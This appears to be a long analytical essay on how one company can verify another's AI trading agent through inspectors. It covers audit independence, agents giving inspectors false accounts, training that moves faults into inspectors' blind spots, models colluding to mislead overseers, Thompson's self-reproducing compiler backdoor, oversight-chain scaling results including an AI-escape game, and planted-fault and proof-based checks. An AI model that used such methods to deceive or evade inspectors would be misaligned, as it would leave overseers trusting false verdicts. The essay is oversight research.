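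Audited companies have set the terms of their own audits before. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of one assessment but did not independently evaluate its data or models. Raji and colleagues also describe an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The monitoring missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. They argue that an audit may be no different in practice from one the company does itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little is required afterwards.

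An inspector also needs access to people who are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries a CNBC report, describes how OpenAI dismissed three employees in 2026. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, an employee who fears dismissal is less likely to tell an inspector where to look.

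The inspector may also depend on A's tools. Describing a large model's features is expensive, so B would save a lot by using descriptions A already has. Any errors in them, accidental or not, would carry over into the inspector's report. Lermen and colleagues found in 2025 that language models used to label features can cooperate to mislead an overseer. Descriptions written by A's models are therefore weak evidence about A's agent.

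Refusing all help from A would also weaken the inspection. After METR audited one of its models, Anthropic said that knowing more about METR's methods would have let it help METR find more concerning behaviour, because getting a model to perform near its limits takes expertise found mostly inside AI companies. But the more A knows about the methods, the better it can prepare for them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests that developers answer specific requests from auditors in good faith, but warns that letting developers influence audits as they please would undermine the auditors' independence.

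### What the agent tells the inspector

Many inspectors talk to the agent or read what it has written. When the inspector is a language model, its verdict depends on the text it reads, so the agent's account could change the verdict without changing what the agent will do. Suppose the inspector asks why the agent shipped an order late, and the agent falsely replies that the customer had agreed to a flexible date. If the inspector believes this, it will record a breach as a kept promise.

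An agent can mislead an inspector without trying to deceive anyone. If A trained it to reassure customers, it may reassure inspectors in the same way. Even without such training, language models often explain their own decisions inaccurately. Training can also make an agent less forthcoming, as the concealment training did in AuditBench.

Some evidence is harder for the agent to explain away because it doesn't depend on how the agent describes itself. Examples are a shipping record from the customer and an experiment in which the inspector replaces an activation and the agent stops delivering. An inspector that keeps the agent's explanations separate from such measurements gives the agent fewer chances to influence the result, although the explanations can still affect which experiments the inspector thinks are worth running.

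### Training that rewards a pass

A's strongest influence is over the agent itself. In the previous section, inspectors had blind spots that unsound agents fell into by chance. Now suppose that A knows which faults the inspector misses, and that every unsound policy has only faults of that kind. The inspector still passes 95% of sound policies, but it passes all of the unsound ones:

P(sound | pass) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.285 / 0.985 ≈ 0.29

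Only 15 of 1,000 agents now fail, and all of them are sound, so a pass slightly lowers B's belief that an agent is sound, from 0.30 to 0.29. If B still trusts the inspector's old error rates, it puts that probability at 0.67, accepts the deal and loses about 4.2 on average. Testing the inspector on ordinary unsound agents would still give a miss rate of 20%, because the inspector is no worse than before.

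It doesn't take every committer to spoil the inspection. If a share f of unsound policies fit the blind spot and the rest don't, the miss rate is

0.20(1 − f) + f = 0.20 + 0.80f

This exceeds B's limit of about 41% once f rises above about 0.26, so B can no longer rely on a pass when roughly a quarter or more of unsound agents fit the blind spot.

A might cause this with good intentions. Retraining an agent until it passes is diligent if the training repairs the faults that the inspector finds. But training that rewards a pass reinforces any change that produces one, including a change that only moves the fault to where the inspector doesn't look. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* makes a similar point about tests of outputs, which is that developers who know the tests can change a model's behaviour on them without fixing the flaws in its reasoning.

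Whether such training helps B depends on how many faults it repairs rather than hides. The inspector would normally catch 560 of the 700 unsound agents. Suppose A's training repairs a share r of these 560 and hides the faults of the rest, and the inspector still misses the other 140. All 1,000 agents then pass, of which 300 + 560r are sound and 700 − 560r are unsound.

| Caught faults that training repairs | B's belief after a pass |
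|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| 38% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.57 |
| All | 0.85 |

If training repairs every fault that the inspector can find, a pass is worth more than it was without training (0.85 instead of 0.67). If it repairs less than about 38% of them, a pass isn't enough for B. But repaired and hidden faults produce the same report, so B can't estimate r from the inspector that A trained against. B would need evidence from a test that wasn't used in the training.

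### What the committer has to fear

Everything so far suggests that B should choose the inspector and get as much access as possible. A has reasons to object to both.

An inspector that B picks might be too strict. B loses 10 every time it turns away a sound agent, so it usually has no reason to want this. But B might also compete with A, or use a failed inspection to demand a lower price, and a bad report could reach A's other customers. The worry can also be political. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with the risks of AI. A company that thinks an evaluator has already made up its mind won't want to give it full access.

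Leaks may be the more serious danger. The network of a trading agent probably contains the lowest price that A would accept, and an inspector that can find out whether the agent would break a promise might find that too. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to A and a leak would cost it 40. A sound agent passes 95% of the time, so opening the network is worthwhile for A only if the chance of a leak is below

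0.95 × 10 / 40 ≈ 0.24

If A uses the same agent with many customers and would lose 400 from a leak, it will accept the inspection only if the chance of a leak is below 2.4%. Above that, A refuses even if its agent is sound. B can't distinguish this refusal from one that hides a fault, so it declines the deal and both are worse off. B therefore has an interest in protecting A's secrets.

Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

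*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes several ways to protect a network during an inspection:

- The inspector sends its analyses to A's servers and gets the results back, but never a copy of the weights. Some results would still let it reconstruct them, so A needs a way to object to particular requests.
- A gives the inspector a mock network on which to develop its tests, then runs the finished tests on the real one.
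- The inspector works at A's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, more than 300 people from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities in this way.
- Contracts and laws punish auditors who reveal or profit from what they learn, as they do in financial auditing.

The first two make it harder for B to trust the result. If A runs the analyses, B relies on A to run them on the right network and return the true output. If A receives the finished tests in advance, it also learns what the inspector is looking for. Inspection at A's premises poses a milder form of the same problem, because A owns the computers.

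The choice of inspector is easier to settle fairly. A and B could agree on a list of acceptable inspectors and draw one at random, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants. Neither company could then pick a favourable inspector from the list. Both could pay into a fund in advance to cover the fee whatever the result. They would still have to agree on which inspectors are good enough, or on someone else to decide.

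## Who vouches for the inspector: the regress of trust

An inspector's report supports A's promise only as far as B trusts the inspector, so whoever decides which inspectors are good enough needs a way to judge them. If the inspector is a neural network, B can't read it directly. B could ask another network to read it, but would then need a reason to trust that network too, which leads to a regress of trust.

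### What doubt about the inspector costs

An inspector is sound if its verdicts depend on what it examined in the way its makers claim. Suppose a sound inspector passes 95% of sound policies and 20% of unsound ones, as before, and an unsound inspector passes everything. Let q be the probability B gives to the inspector being sound. A sound policy then passes with probability 0.95q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.05q, and an unsound policy with probability 0.20q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.80q. With B's prior of 0.3,

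P(sound policy | pass) = 0.3(1 − 0.05q) / (0.3(1 − 0.05q) + 0.7(1 − 0.80q))

| B's trust in the inspector (q) | B's belief in the agent after a pass | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | Relies |
| 90% | 0.59 | Relies |
| 73% | 0.50 | Either |
| 50% | 0.41 | Declines |
| 0% | 0.30 | Declines |

B breaks even when the belief is exactly 0.5, which happens when the two terms in the denominator are equal:

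0.3(1 − 0.05q) = 0.7(1 − 0.80q), so 0.545q = 0.4 and q ≈ 0.73

So B can use the inspector only if it is at least 73% sure that the inspector is sound. Above that point, the inspection is worth 5.45q − 4 to B on average, where q is how sure B is. That is about 0.9 if B is 90% sure and 1.45 if B is certain.

A pass is also mild evidence that the inspector is unsound. A sound inspector would pass only 42.5% of agents like A's, while an unsound one would pass them all. After a pass, B's trust in the inspector therefore falls from 90% to 79%. In this simple model, a single fail would prove that the inspector is sound. A real inspector could be unsound more subtly, for example by misjudging only agents from A.

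### Adding a second inspector

Suppose B thinks its inspector has a 50% chance of being sound, which is too low to rely on. B hires a second inspector to examine the first, and the first passes. Assume that inspectors are as accurate about one another as they are about trading agents, and that their errors are independent. How much this result should change B's confidence in the first inspector depends on how much B trusts the second.

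| B's trust in the second inspector | Trust in the first, once the second passes it | Belief in A's agent, once the first passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.45 |
| 82% | 73% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 83% | 0.55 |

The second inspector has never looked at A's agent, so it can help only by raising B's trust in the first. B has to be 82% sure of the second inspector before the arrangement is useful, whereas it would have needed to be only 73% sure of the first.

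If B trusts the second inspector that much, B would do better to have it examine the agent directly. At 90% trust, a direct pass gives a belief of 0.59 instead of 0.52. B might still use the second inspector on the first because the second is too weak to make sense of a frontier-size agent, or because B wants to examine the first inspector thoroughly and then use it on hundreds of agents.

### Three ways the regress could end

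Philosophers study a more general version of this problem, which concerns reasons for belief. Klein's *Infinitism* describes someone who gives a reason for a belief and must then give a reason for that reason, and so on. The process can continue for ever, return to a reason already given, or stop at something with no further reason behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* presents the main theories about the structure of justification as responses to a single sceptical argument. Infinitists accept the endless series, coherentists think beliefs can support one another, and foundationalists think some beliefs need no support from others.

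For inspectors, the corresponding options are an endless chain, a circle in which inspectors vouch for one another, and a trust anchor, which B accepts without another inspector vouching for it.

### An endless chain

A longer chain of inspectors raises B's trust, but by less with each inspector added. Suppose B gives every inspector a 50% chance of being sound before anyone examines it, and each inspector passes the one below. B's trust in the bottom inspector, which examines A's agent, is 62% with two inspectors in the chain, 66% with three and 67% with four. It never gets above 68%, however long the chain is. B's belief in the agent then levels off at about 0.48, which is too low for B to accept.

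If B instead starts with 55% trust in each inspector, a chain of four gets B just past the 73% it needs. So a chain can make up for a small shortage of trust, but B has to have most of that trust already. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors share no blind spots, which is unlikely if they are similar networks.

In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) defend a new solution to the philosophical regress, starting from the idea that good reasons are usually probabilistic. The title fits B's chain. Each link adds its own errors, so the longer the chain, the less it matters how far B trusts the inspector at the top.

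A higher inspector might read only the report from the level below and never examine the network behind it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that extra layers add nothing to such a stack. If each judge acts only on the text it receives from the previous one, no later judge can have finer information than an earlier one. For example, if the first inspector writes the same report about a sound agent and an unsound one, the judge above it receives identical text in both cases, and so does every judge further up. A second inspector therefore has to examine the first one's network or repeat its experiments, not just grade its report.

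*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a more sweeping objection. It credits Yampolskiy with identifying the "verifier regress" in 2017 and argues that the same obstacle recurs at every level. The obstacle is related to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property. A system can change itself in ways that a weaker overseer cannot detect, while an overseer as general as the system is just as hard to verify. Any finite tower of verifiers therefore has an uncertified level at the top.

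This is a strong argument against certainty, but a theorem about all possible programs doesn't rule out knowing something about a particular one. At the original stakes, B needs only a belief of 0.5. The chain doesn't get B even that far, because B starts with too little trust in any of the inspectors.

### A circle of inspectors

Two inspectors, X and Y, are enough to form a circle if they examine each other. B gives each a 50% chance of being sound, independently of the other. The table shows the probability that both pass.

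| X and Y | Prior probability | Chance that each passes the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 0.25 | 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 |
| Only X sound | 0.25 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Only Y sound | 0.25 | 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Both unsound | 0.25 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

All four cases start out equally likely, so after two passes B's trust in X is

(0.90 + 0.20) / (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 1) ≈ 0.48

B trusts X slightly less than before, because two unsound inspectors are even more likely to pass each other than two sound ones. Mutual passes raise B's trust only if it starts above about 53%. They raise it from 70% to 79%, and from 90% to 96%. To reach the 73% it needs, B must start at about 66%.

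Philosophers have found the same pattern among witnesses. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* says that agreement makes a claim more probable only if the witnesses have some individual credibility, and argues that coherentists can accept this. B's arithmetic fits weak foundationalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes as a compromise on which coherence can't justify beliefs from scratch but can strengthen ones that already have some support.

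#### Guards that have something to lose

So far the circle only reveals whether its members are sound. Among people, being watched also changes behavior, which gives circles a better chance. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, argues that three guards can be enough to enforce a rule, although Juvenal's remark that guards need guarding too seems to require infinitely many. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. The circle works if watching a guard makes that guard truthful.

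Hurwicz gives reasons why that condition sometimes holds. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, follow the rules for ethical reasons and have enough power or standing to discourage misconduct by others. In a democracy, voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corrupt officials, so the people whom the lowest guards protect are also the highest guards. Self-interest can also motivate enforcement. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that advanced their own careers and protected them from blame.

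Inspection firms could form a circle like this. Suppose A offers a firm 2 for a false pass, and the firm would lose 10 in future business if anyone exposed it. Cheating pays only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. If another firm checks the work properly and exposes 80% of false passes, a firm that cheats gains 2 but loses 8 on average, so it does better by being honest. The checking firm stays honest for the same reason, because a third firm checks its work.

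However, if all the firms approve one another's work without checking it, nobody risks exposure and each firm gains by cheating. Hurwicz notes that a normally law-abiding player may not benefit from obeying the rules when everyone else is breaking them. The circle can therefore settle into general honesty or general dishonesty. Someone outside it may have to push it toward honesty, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat by repeating the auditors' measurements unannounced.

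These incentives act on firms, and an honest firm can unknowingly sell an unsound inspector. The threat of lost business motivates the firm to test its inspector carefully but doesn't enable it to read the network.

### Stopping at a trust anchor

Many people would end the chain of trust with a human. In *AI auditing AI* (Shark), a public-administration scholar asks who audits the auditor and answers that humans must remain in the loop at some point. But according to the same article, humans cannot keep up with today's AI. A person who approves an inspector's report without being able to check it does not end the chain.

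*Grading the Graders* (2026) looks for more definite stopping points. A chain can end at the core of a system that settles its questions mechanically, such as a small program that checks proofs. It can also end at a definition or a conventional standard, as in calibration, where each instrument is checked against a better one until the chain reaches a unit fixed by definition. The paper recommends asking which of these ends a particular chain, since no stopping point can be universal. Its own system uses a different one for each of three kinds of check.

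A trust anchor has to be trustworthy as well as convenient, and an old problem in computer security shows how one that seems safe can fail.

#### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the form that the machine runs. Reading a program's source seems to be a good way to find out what it does. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that it isn't enough. His argument has three stages:

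1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, together with any extra material it carries.
2. A compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so an older version compiles each new one. To make it recognise `\v` as a vertical tab, Thompson first had to write in the source that this character has the code 11. After he had compiled and installed that version, he could replace the 11 with `\v`, and the compiler still produced the right code.
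3. A compiler can retain an attack in the same way. Thompson added an instruction that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. So he added another instruction that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both instructions whenever it was compiled. He then compiled this version once and removed both instructions from the source.

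From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but every new compiler carried the attack and every login program it compiled accepted the secret password. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself. He could also have hidden the attack in other software that handles programs, or in the hardware's microcode.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. He also altered the disassembler, a tool for examining binaries, to hide the attack. That is the most worrying part of the story for B, because a disassembler does for binaries roughly what an inspector does for networks.

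#### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler's paper describes a defence that Henry Spencer proposed in 1998. It uses a second compiler to check the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler itself, and confirm that this reproduces its binary exactly. If it doesn't, something other than an attack may be causing differences.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, but its binary will normally look different, because another compiler produced it.
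3. Use that result to compile the source again.
4. Compare the new binary with the suspect one, bit for bit.

If the two match, the suspect binary contains nothing that isn't in its source. The suspect compiler wasn't used in steps 2 and 3, so it couldn't have inserted an attack there. The program from step 2 should follow the source's instructions exactly, so it should turn the same input into the same binary. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the widely used compiler gcc as the check.

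The method makes four assumptions. The second compiler and the machines it runs on must not carry an attack that affects this test in the same way. The second compiler must interpret the language as the suspect compiler does. Settings that affect the output must match. The compiler under test must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input.

The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It could contain an attack on some other program. Wheeler recommends choosing one that a different team wrote, preferably long before the suspect compiler existed, and running it on a different kind of machine. An attacker would then have to subvert two unrelated compilers in a coordinated way. This is a useful model for B because it replaces full trust in one compiler with the much weaker assumption that nobody has done that.

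#### Why the method doesn't carry over to inspectors

Two trained inspectors may describe the same agent in different words even if both are sound, because they start from different weights and learn from different data. Two honest inspectors with the usual error rates and independent mistakes will also reach different verdicts on 9.5% of sound agents and 32% of unsound ones, or about one in four across agents like A's. With deterministic compilers, a single differing bit is a reason for suspicion, but a disagreement between inspectors could be an ordinary mistake.

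Agreement between separately trained networks is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated compilers. Two such compilers are unlikely to contain the same hidden attack by accident, but the networks often share unplanned errors.

Even an exact match would give B less assurance than Wheeler's method provides. His method shows only that a binary corresponds to its source, which could itself contain attacks, but people can then read the source. A network has no equivalent text that spells out its behaviour. If the firm that made the inspector could repeat its training exactly and get the same weights, B would know that the inspector came from the stated data and code, but not what it had learned from them.

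*Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) applies Thompson's problem to language models that write code, and proposes having diverse models check one another's work. This keeps Wheeler's idea of diversity but replaces his exact comparison with the models' judgments, so it is vulnerable to errors the models share.

#### What an anchor leaves to be trusted

Anchors that avoid trained networks also have limits. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build software that checks the results of other programs, and independent checkers confirm the proofs that this software is correct. The paper concludes, "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it." Once the code and proofs have been checked, everything depends on the specifications, the precise statements of what the software should do, and no proof can establish that a specification matches what its users meant. Agents also write the specifications,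 and people and independent reviewers who examined them found defects, some in published standards.

B would have the same trouble with A's promise. A flawless proof that the agent will ship the goods by Friday would not help B if B needed them to arrive by then.

Cryptographic audits shift trust in a similar way. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) uses proofs that let a company demonstrate a fact about a file without revealing the file. The auditor no longer has to trust the company's honesty about that fact, but must trust the cryptography and the mechanism that ties the proof to the right file. This requires much narrower trust than relying on a whole network, and many people can examine both. They are better places to end the regress than another inspector, as long as B cares about the fact they establish.

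### How far a chain can reach from its anchor

An anchor, such as a human expert, may be too limited to examine A's agent. One option is a chain that starts at the anchor, with each trusted model examining a somewhat stronger one.

Judging by B's numbers, such a chain should be short. Suppose the anchor is beyond doubt but still makes the usual mistakes, and B gives each network between the anchor and A's agent a 50% chance of being sound. If the anchor examines B's inspector directly and passes it, B's trust in it is 83%. With one network in between, B's trust is 74%, which is just enough for B to accept. With two in between, it is 70%, which is too low, so B declines.

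Some researchers hope to build at least a first inspector that people can trust. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks it may be possible to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves. He considers this much easier than aligning a system smarter than any person.

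Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well such chains might work. They had up to 14 language models play four games, in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary. Every model played both roles against the others, so each got a separate rating as overseer and as adversary. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the probability that an overseer rated E₁ beats an adversary rated E₂ is

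1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. The team measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site that compares chatbots, and then estimated how each game's ratings change as models get stronger.

They used these estimates to calculate the success rate of a chain that starts with a trusted model and ends with one rated 400 points higher in general ability. Each model, once overseen, oversees the next, and the chain succeeds only if every step does. The rates below use the best number of steps for each game.

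| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models have argued for opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story about an AI company | 9.4% |

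Debate has the highest rate only because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to B's problem. Greater ability helped adversaries more than it helped overseers, which is a bad sign for long chains. But it helped adversaries mainly by making them more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger adversaries were no more likely to escape notice. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

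All four rates are well below the 73% trust that B needs in its inspector, but they apply to a harsher case, in which the stronger model is trying to defeat its overseer. B is only unsure whether its inspector is sound. The rates are also rough. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points (1,103 to 1,377), so the figures for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond anything the team observed. The adversaries misbehaved because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, then multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. In a real chain, an error at one step could make later errors more or less likely.

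The model is more useful for deciding how many steps to take. Suppose overseers and adversaries each gain one point of skill for every point of general ability, and an overseer beats an equally able adversary 91% of the time. If the adversary is 400 points more able than the overseer, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time (0.76² ≈ 0.58). With three equal steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 56% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally able adversary, a single step is still the best choice, although it succeeds only 9% of the time.

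## Checks the counterparty can make without trusting the inspector

Company B can avoid long chains of inspectors if it can check an inspector or its output using only things it already trusts. It could test the inspector on agents with known faults, repeat its experiments, demand a proof, have a rival inspector challenge it, or use an inspector simple enough for people to examine. Any of these could serve as a trust anchor, but each checks something different.

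### Secret tests with known answers

B doesn't know whether A's trading agent is sound, but it can commission agents it knows are unsound. It can then mix these with real agents sent to the inspector and count how many of the unsound ones the inspector catches. B doesn't need to understand the inspector to do this.

Rahman (2012) showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* that such tests can also motivate a monitor whose work nobody else sees. An earlier version (Rahman 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she paid a bonus for mismatches, Bob would report one every night, and if she paid a flat wage, he could skip the count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to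 know which report will earn his wage.

In a second example, an owner secretly tells a worker, Friday, to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. The monitor, Robinson, can find out what Friday did at a cost of 1. The owner pays Robinson 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. With μ = 0.9, the payments are 1.11 and 10. If Robinson looks, he earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average and keeps 1 after the cost. If he never looks and always reports work, he also keeps 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 on average. If the owner doubles both payments, Robinson does better by looking, because he keeps 3 on average instead of 2.

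Airport security similarly superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into the work of people who rate images.

Rahman also offers a way to end the regress. If a monitor departs from its instructions in a way that nobody could detect, whatever the workers did, its reports must respond to misconduct exactly as they would under proper monitoring. The departure therefore does no harm. By this reasoning, B needn't care how an inspector reaches its verdicts if they would be right in every possible case, but B can test only some of those cases.

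B can't copy Ann's payments exactly, because Ann knows what Bob should find every night, but B doesn't know the right verdict on A's agent. B can therefore pay the inspection firm by results only on the planted agents. Some of these have to be sound, because otherwise the firm could get them all right by failing every agent.

The scheme also depends on secrecy. Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had asked him to do, and both could then avoid any effort. Likewise, if the inspection firm learned which agents B had planted, it could examine those properly and sell A a passing result. Larger payments for accuracy make such deals less attractive, but there are limits to what anyone can pay. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, found that when guardians have no ethical motives and can bribe their neighbours in the chain, monitoring is impossible unless rewards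 or punishments are unbounded.

#### How many planted faults B needs

An inspector that misses a share m of planted faults will catch all n of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 5% and 59 faults, that is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If the inspector catches all 59, B can therefore put its miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. This means that an inspector with a miss rate of 5% or more would do so well less than 5% of the time. Quality Digest gives the same number as a common rule for sampling manufactured goods, with the general formula

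n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − m)

For a miss rate below 1%, the number is 299 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495), which Process Excellence Network also gives.

| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Planted faults, all caught | Relevance to B |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 6 | The most B can tolerate at the original stakes |
| 20% | 14 | The rate B assumed at the start |
| 5% | 59 | |
| 4.5% | 66 | The most B can tolerate if a breach would cost it 90 |
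| 1% | 299 | |

At the original stakes, six planted faults are enough. But an inspector with a true miss rate of 20% would catch all six only about a quarter of the time, so B should run a longer test and allow some misses. If the inspector missed 20 faults out of 100, B could be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 28%, which is well within the limit.

#### Faults that nobody planted

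A factory tester draws a random sample from the batch in question. B can't sample unsound trading agents this way, because it would need to know already which agents are unsound. Instead, it plants faults that somebody has thought of and knows how to train into a network, so the 5% applies only to faults like those.

Suppose that a share w of real unsound agents have faults like the planted ones. The inspector misses 5% of these agents and passes 95% of the others, just as it passes sound agents. Its overall miss rate is

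0.05w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.95 − 0.90w

B can rely on a pass only if w is at least 60%. Raising the number of planted faults from 59 to 299 lowers the first term to 0.01w, but w must still be at least 58%. Planting a greater variety of faults would help more, but it is harder than making more copies of the same few. AuditBench's 56 models cover only 14 behaviours.

Planted agents may also be easier to catch than real ones, as the directly trained quirks were in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments. A perfect score on 59 planted agents could therefore overstate how well the inspector catches real ones.

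### Experiments that B can repeat

An inspector can give B a list of experiments along with its verdict. Each entry records the input, the component the inspector changed and the output that followed. B can repeat any of these experiments if it has A's weights and a short program that runs the network and replaces activations. B has to trust that program and the computer it runs on, but not the inspector.

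B can check a random sample instead of repeating the whole list. Suppose the inspector lists 1,000 results and B repeats 59 of them. If all 59 match, B can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the results are wrong. Unlike the test with planted faults, this check uses a true random sample, because B can draw from the whole list.

The results can all be right even if the conclusion is wrong. For example, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine two reorderings of five items into one. Stander and colleagues had earlier proposed that the networks' neurons sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that move one particular item to one particular place, and the results of their causal interventions were consistent with this. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on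 a network where they knew the explanation couldn't hold, and the results pointed in the same direction. Anyone who repeated the original experiments would have confirmed the numbers without learning that they were weak evidence for the explanation.

B could reduce this risk by choosing some of the experiments itself. It would write new deals, ask the inspector to predict what each intervention will do, and then run the interventions. A wrong explanation that passed the inspector's own tests might fail these.

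Even so, experiments cover only the inputs that someone tries. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much this matters for circuits in small image classifiers. They looked for circuits that give nearly the same output as the whole network when everything else is fixed at zero. The usual method tests this on sampled images, and every circuit it found would have passed a rerun on those images. But only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset, also matched the network on every image within a small distance of the sampled ones.

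### Certificates that a small program can check

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one, so a powerful inspector that the counterparty doesn't trust could find the proof, and a small program that people can read could check it.

Wu and colleagues state exactly what such a program has to guarantee. It receives the network's weights θ and an explanation π of how the network works, and returns a number V(θ, π). If α is the network's true accuracy, the program must satisfy

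V(θ, π) ≤ α for every π

A false explanation can then make the guarantee too low to be useful, but never too high. If B had a program like this for A's promise, a dishonest inspector could only waste B's time.

Their own program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. For each input, it calculates the idealised network's lead, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other answer. It then calculates the most that this lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 5 and could shrink by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If it could shrink by as much as 7, the program counts the input as a failure, even though the real network may well get it right.

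#### What the proofs have achieved

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this approach on 151 transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and a total of 8,320 weights. The head attends far more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time.

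There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can prove the accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which use knowledge of the mechanism to reduce the computation. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
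| Check the three paths through the network separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use worst-case estimates to avoid the slowest steps | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two of the paths | 28.3% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input. It works because if a network of this type is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs built from them. The proofs that take less computation give much weaker guarantees, although the networks are just as accurate as before.

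The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. Small errors in different parts of a network may largely cancel out, but the proof has to treat them as adding up unless someone can show that they cancel. If each of 30 layers could enlarge an error by 10%, for example, the proof would have to allow for a 17-fold increase (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to short proofs about larger networks, and suspect there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

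#### Later progress

The networks in this study had no MLPs, which do much of the computation in a normal transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aimed to bound the behaviour of an MLP in a network that does modular arithmetic, using the weights and without running the MLP on every input.

Wu and colleagues studied networks that also have a layer of neurons. They trained 100 and could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, about three times faster than by trying every input. For roughly half of the networks, the guarantee was zero. Inspection showed that many of these did not work as explained, so the failed proofs had revealed a gap in understanding. Stander and colleagues' explanation, which had survived its causal interventions, never produced a guarantee above zero.

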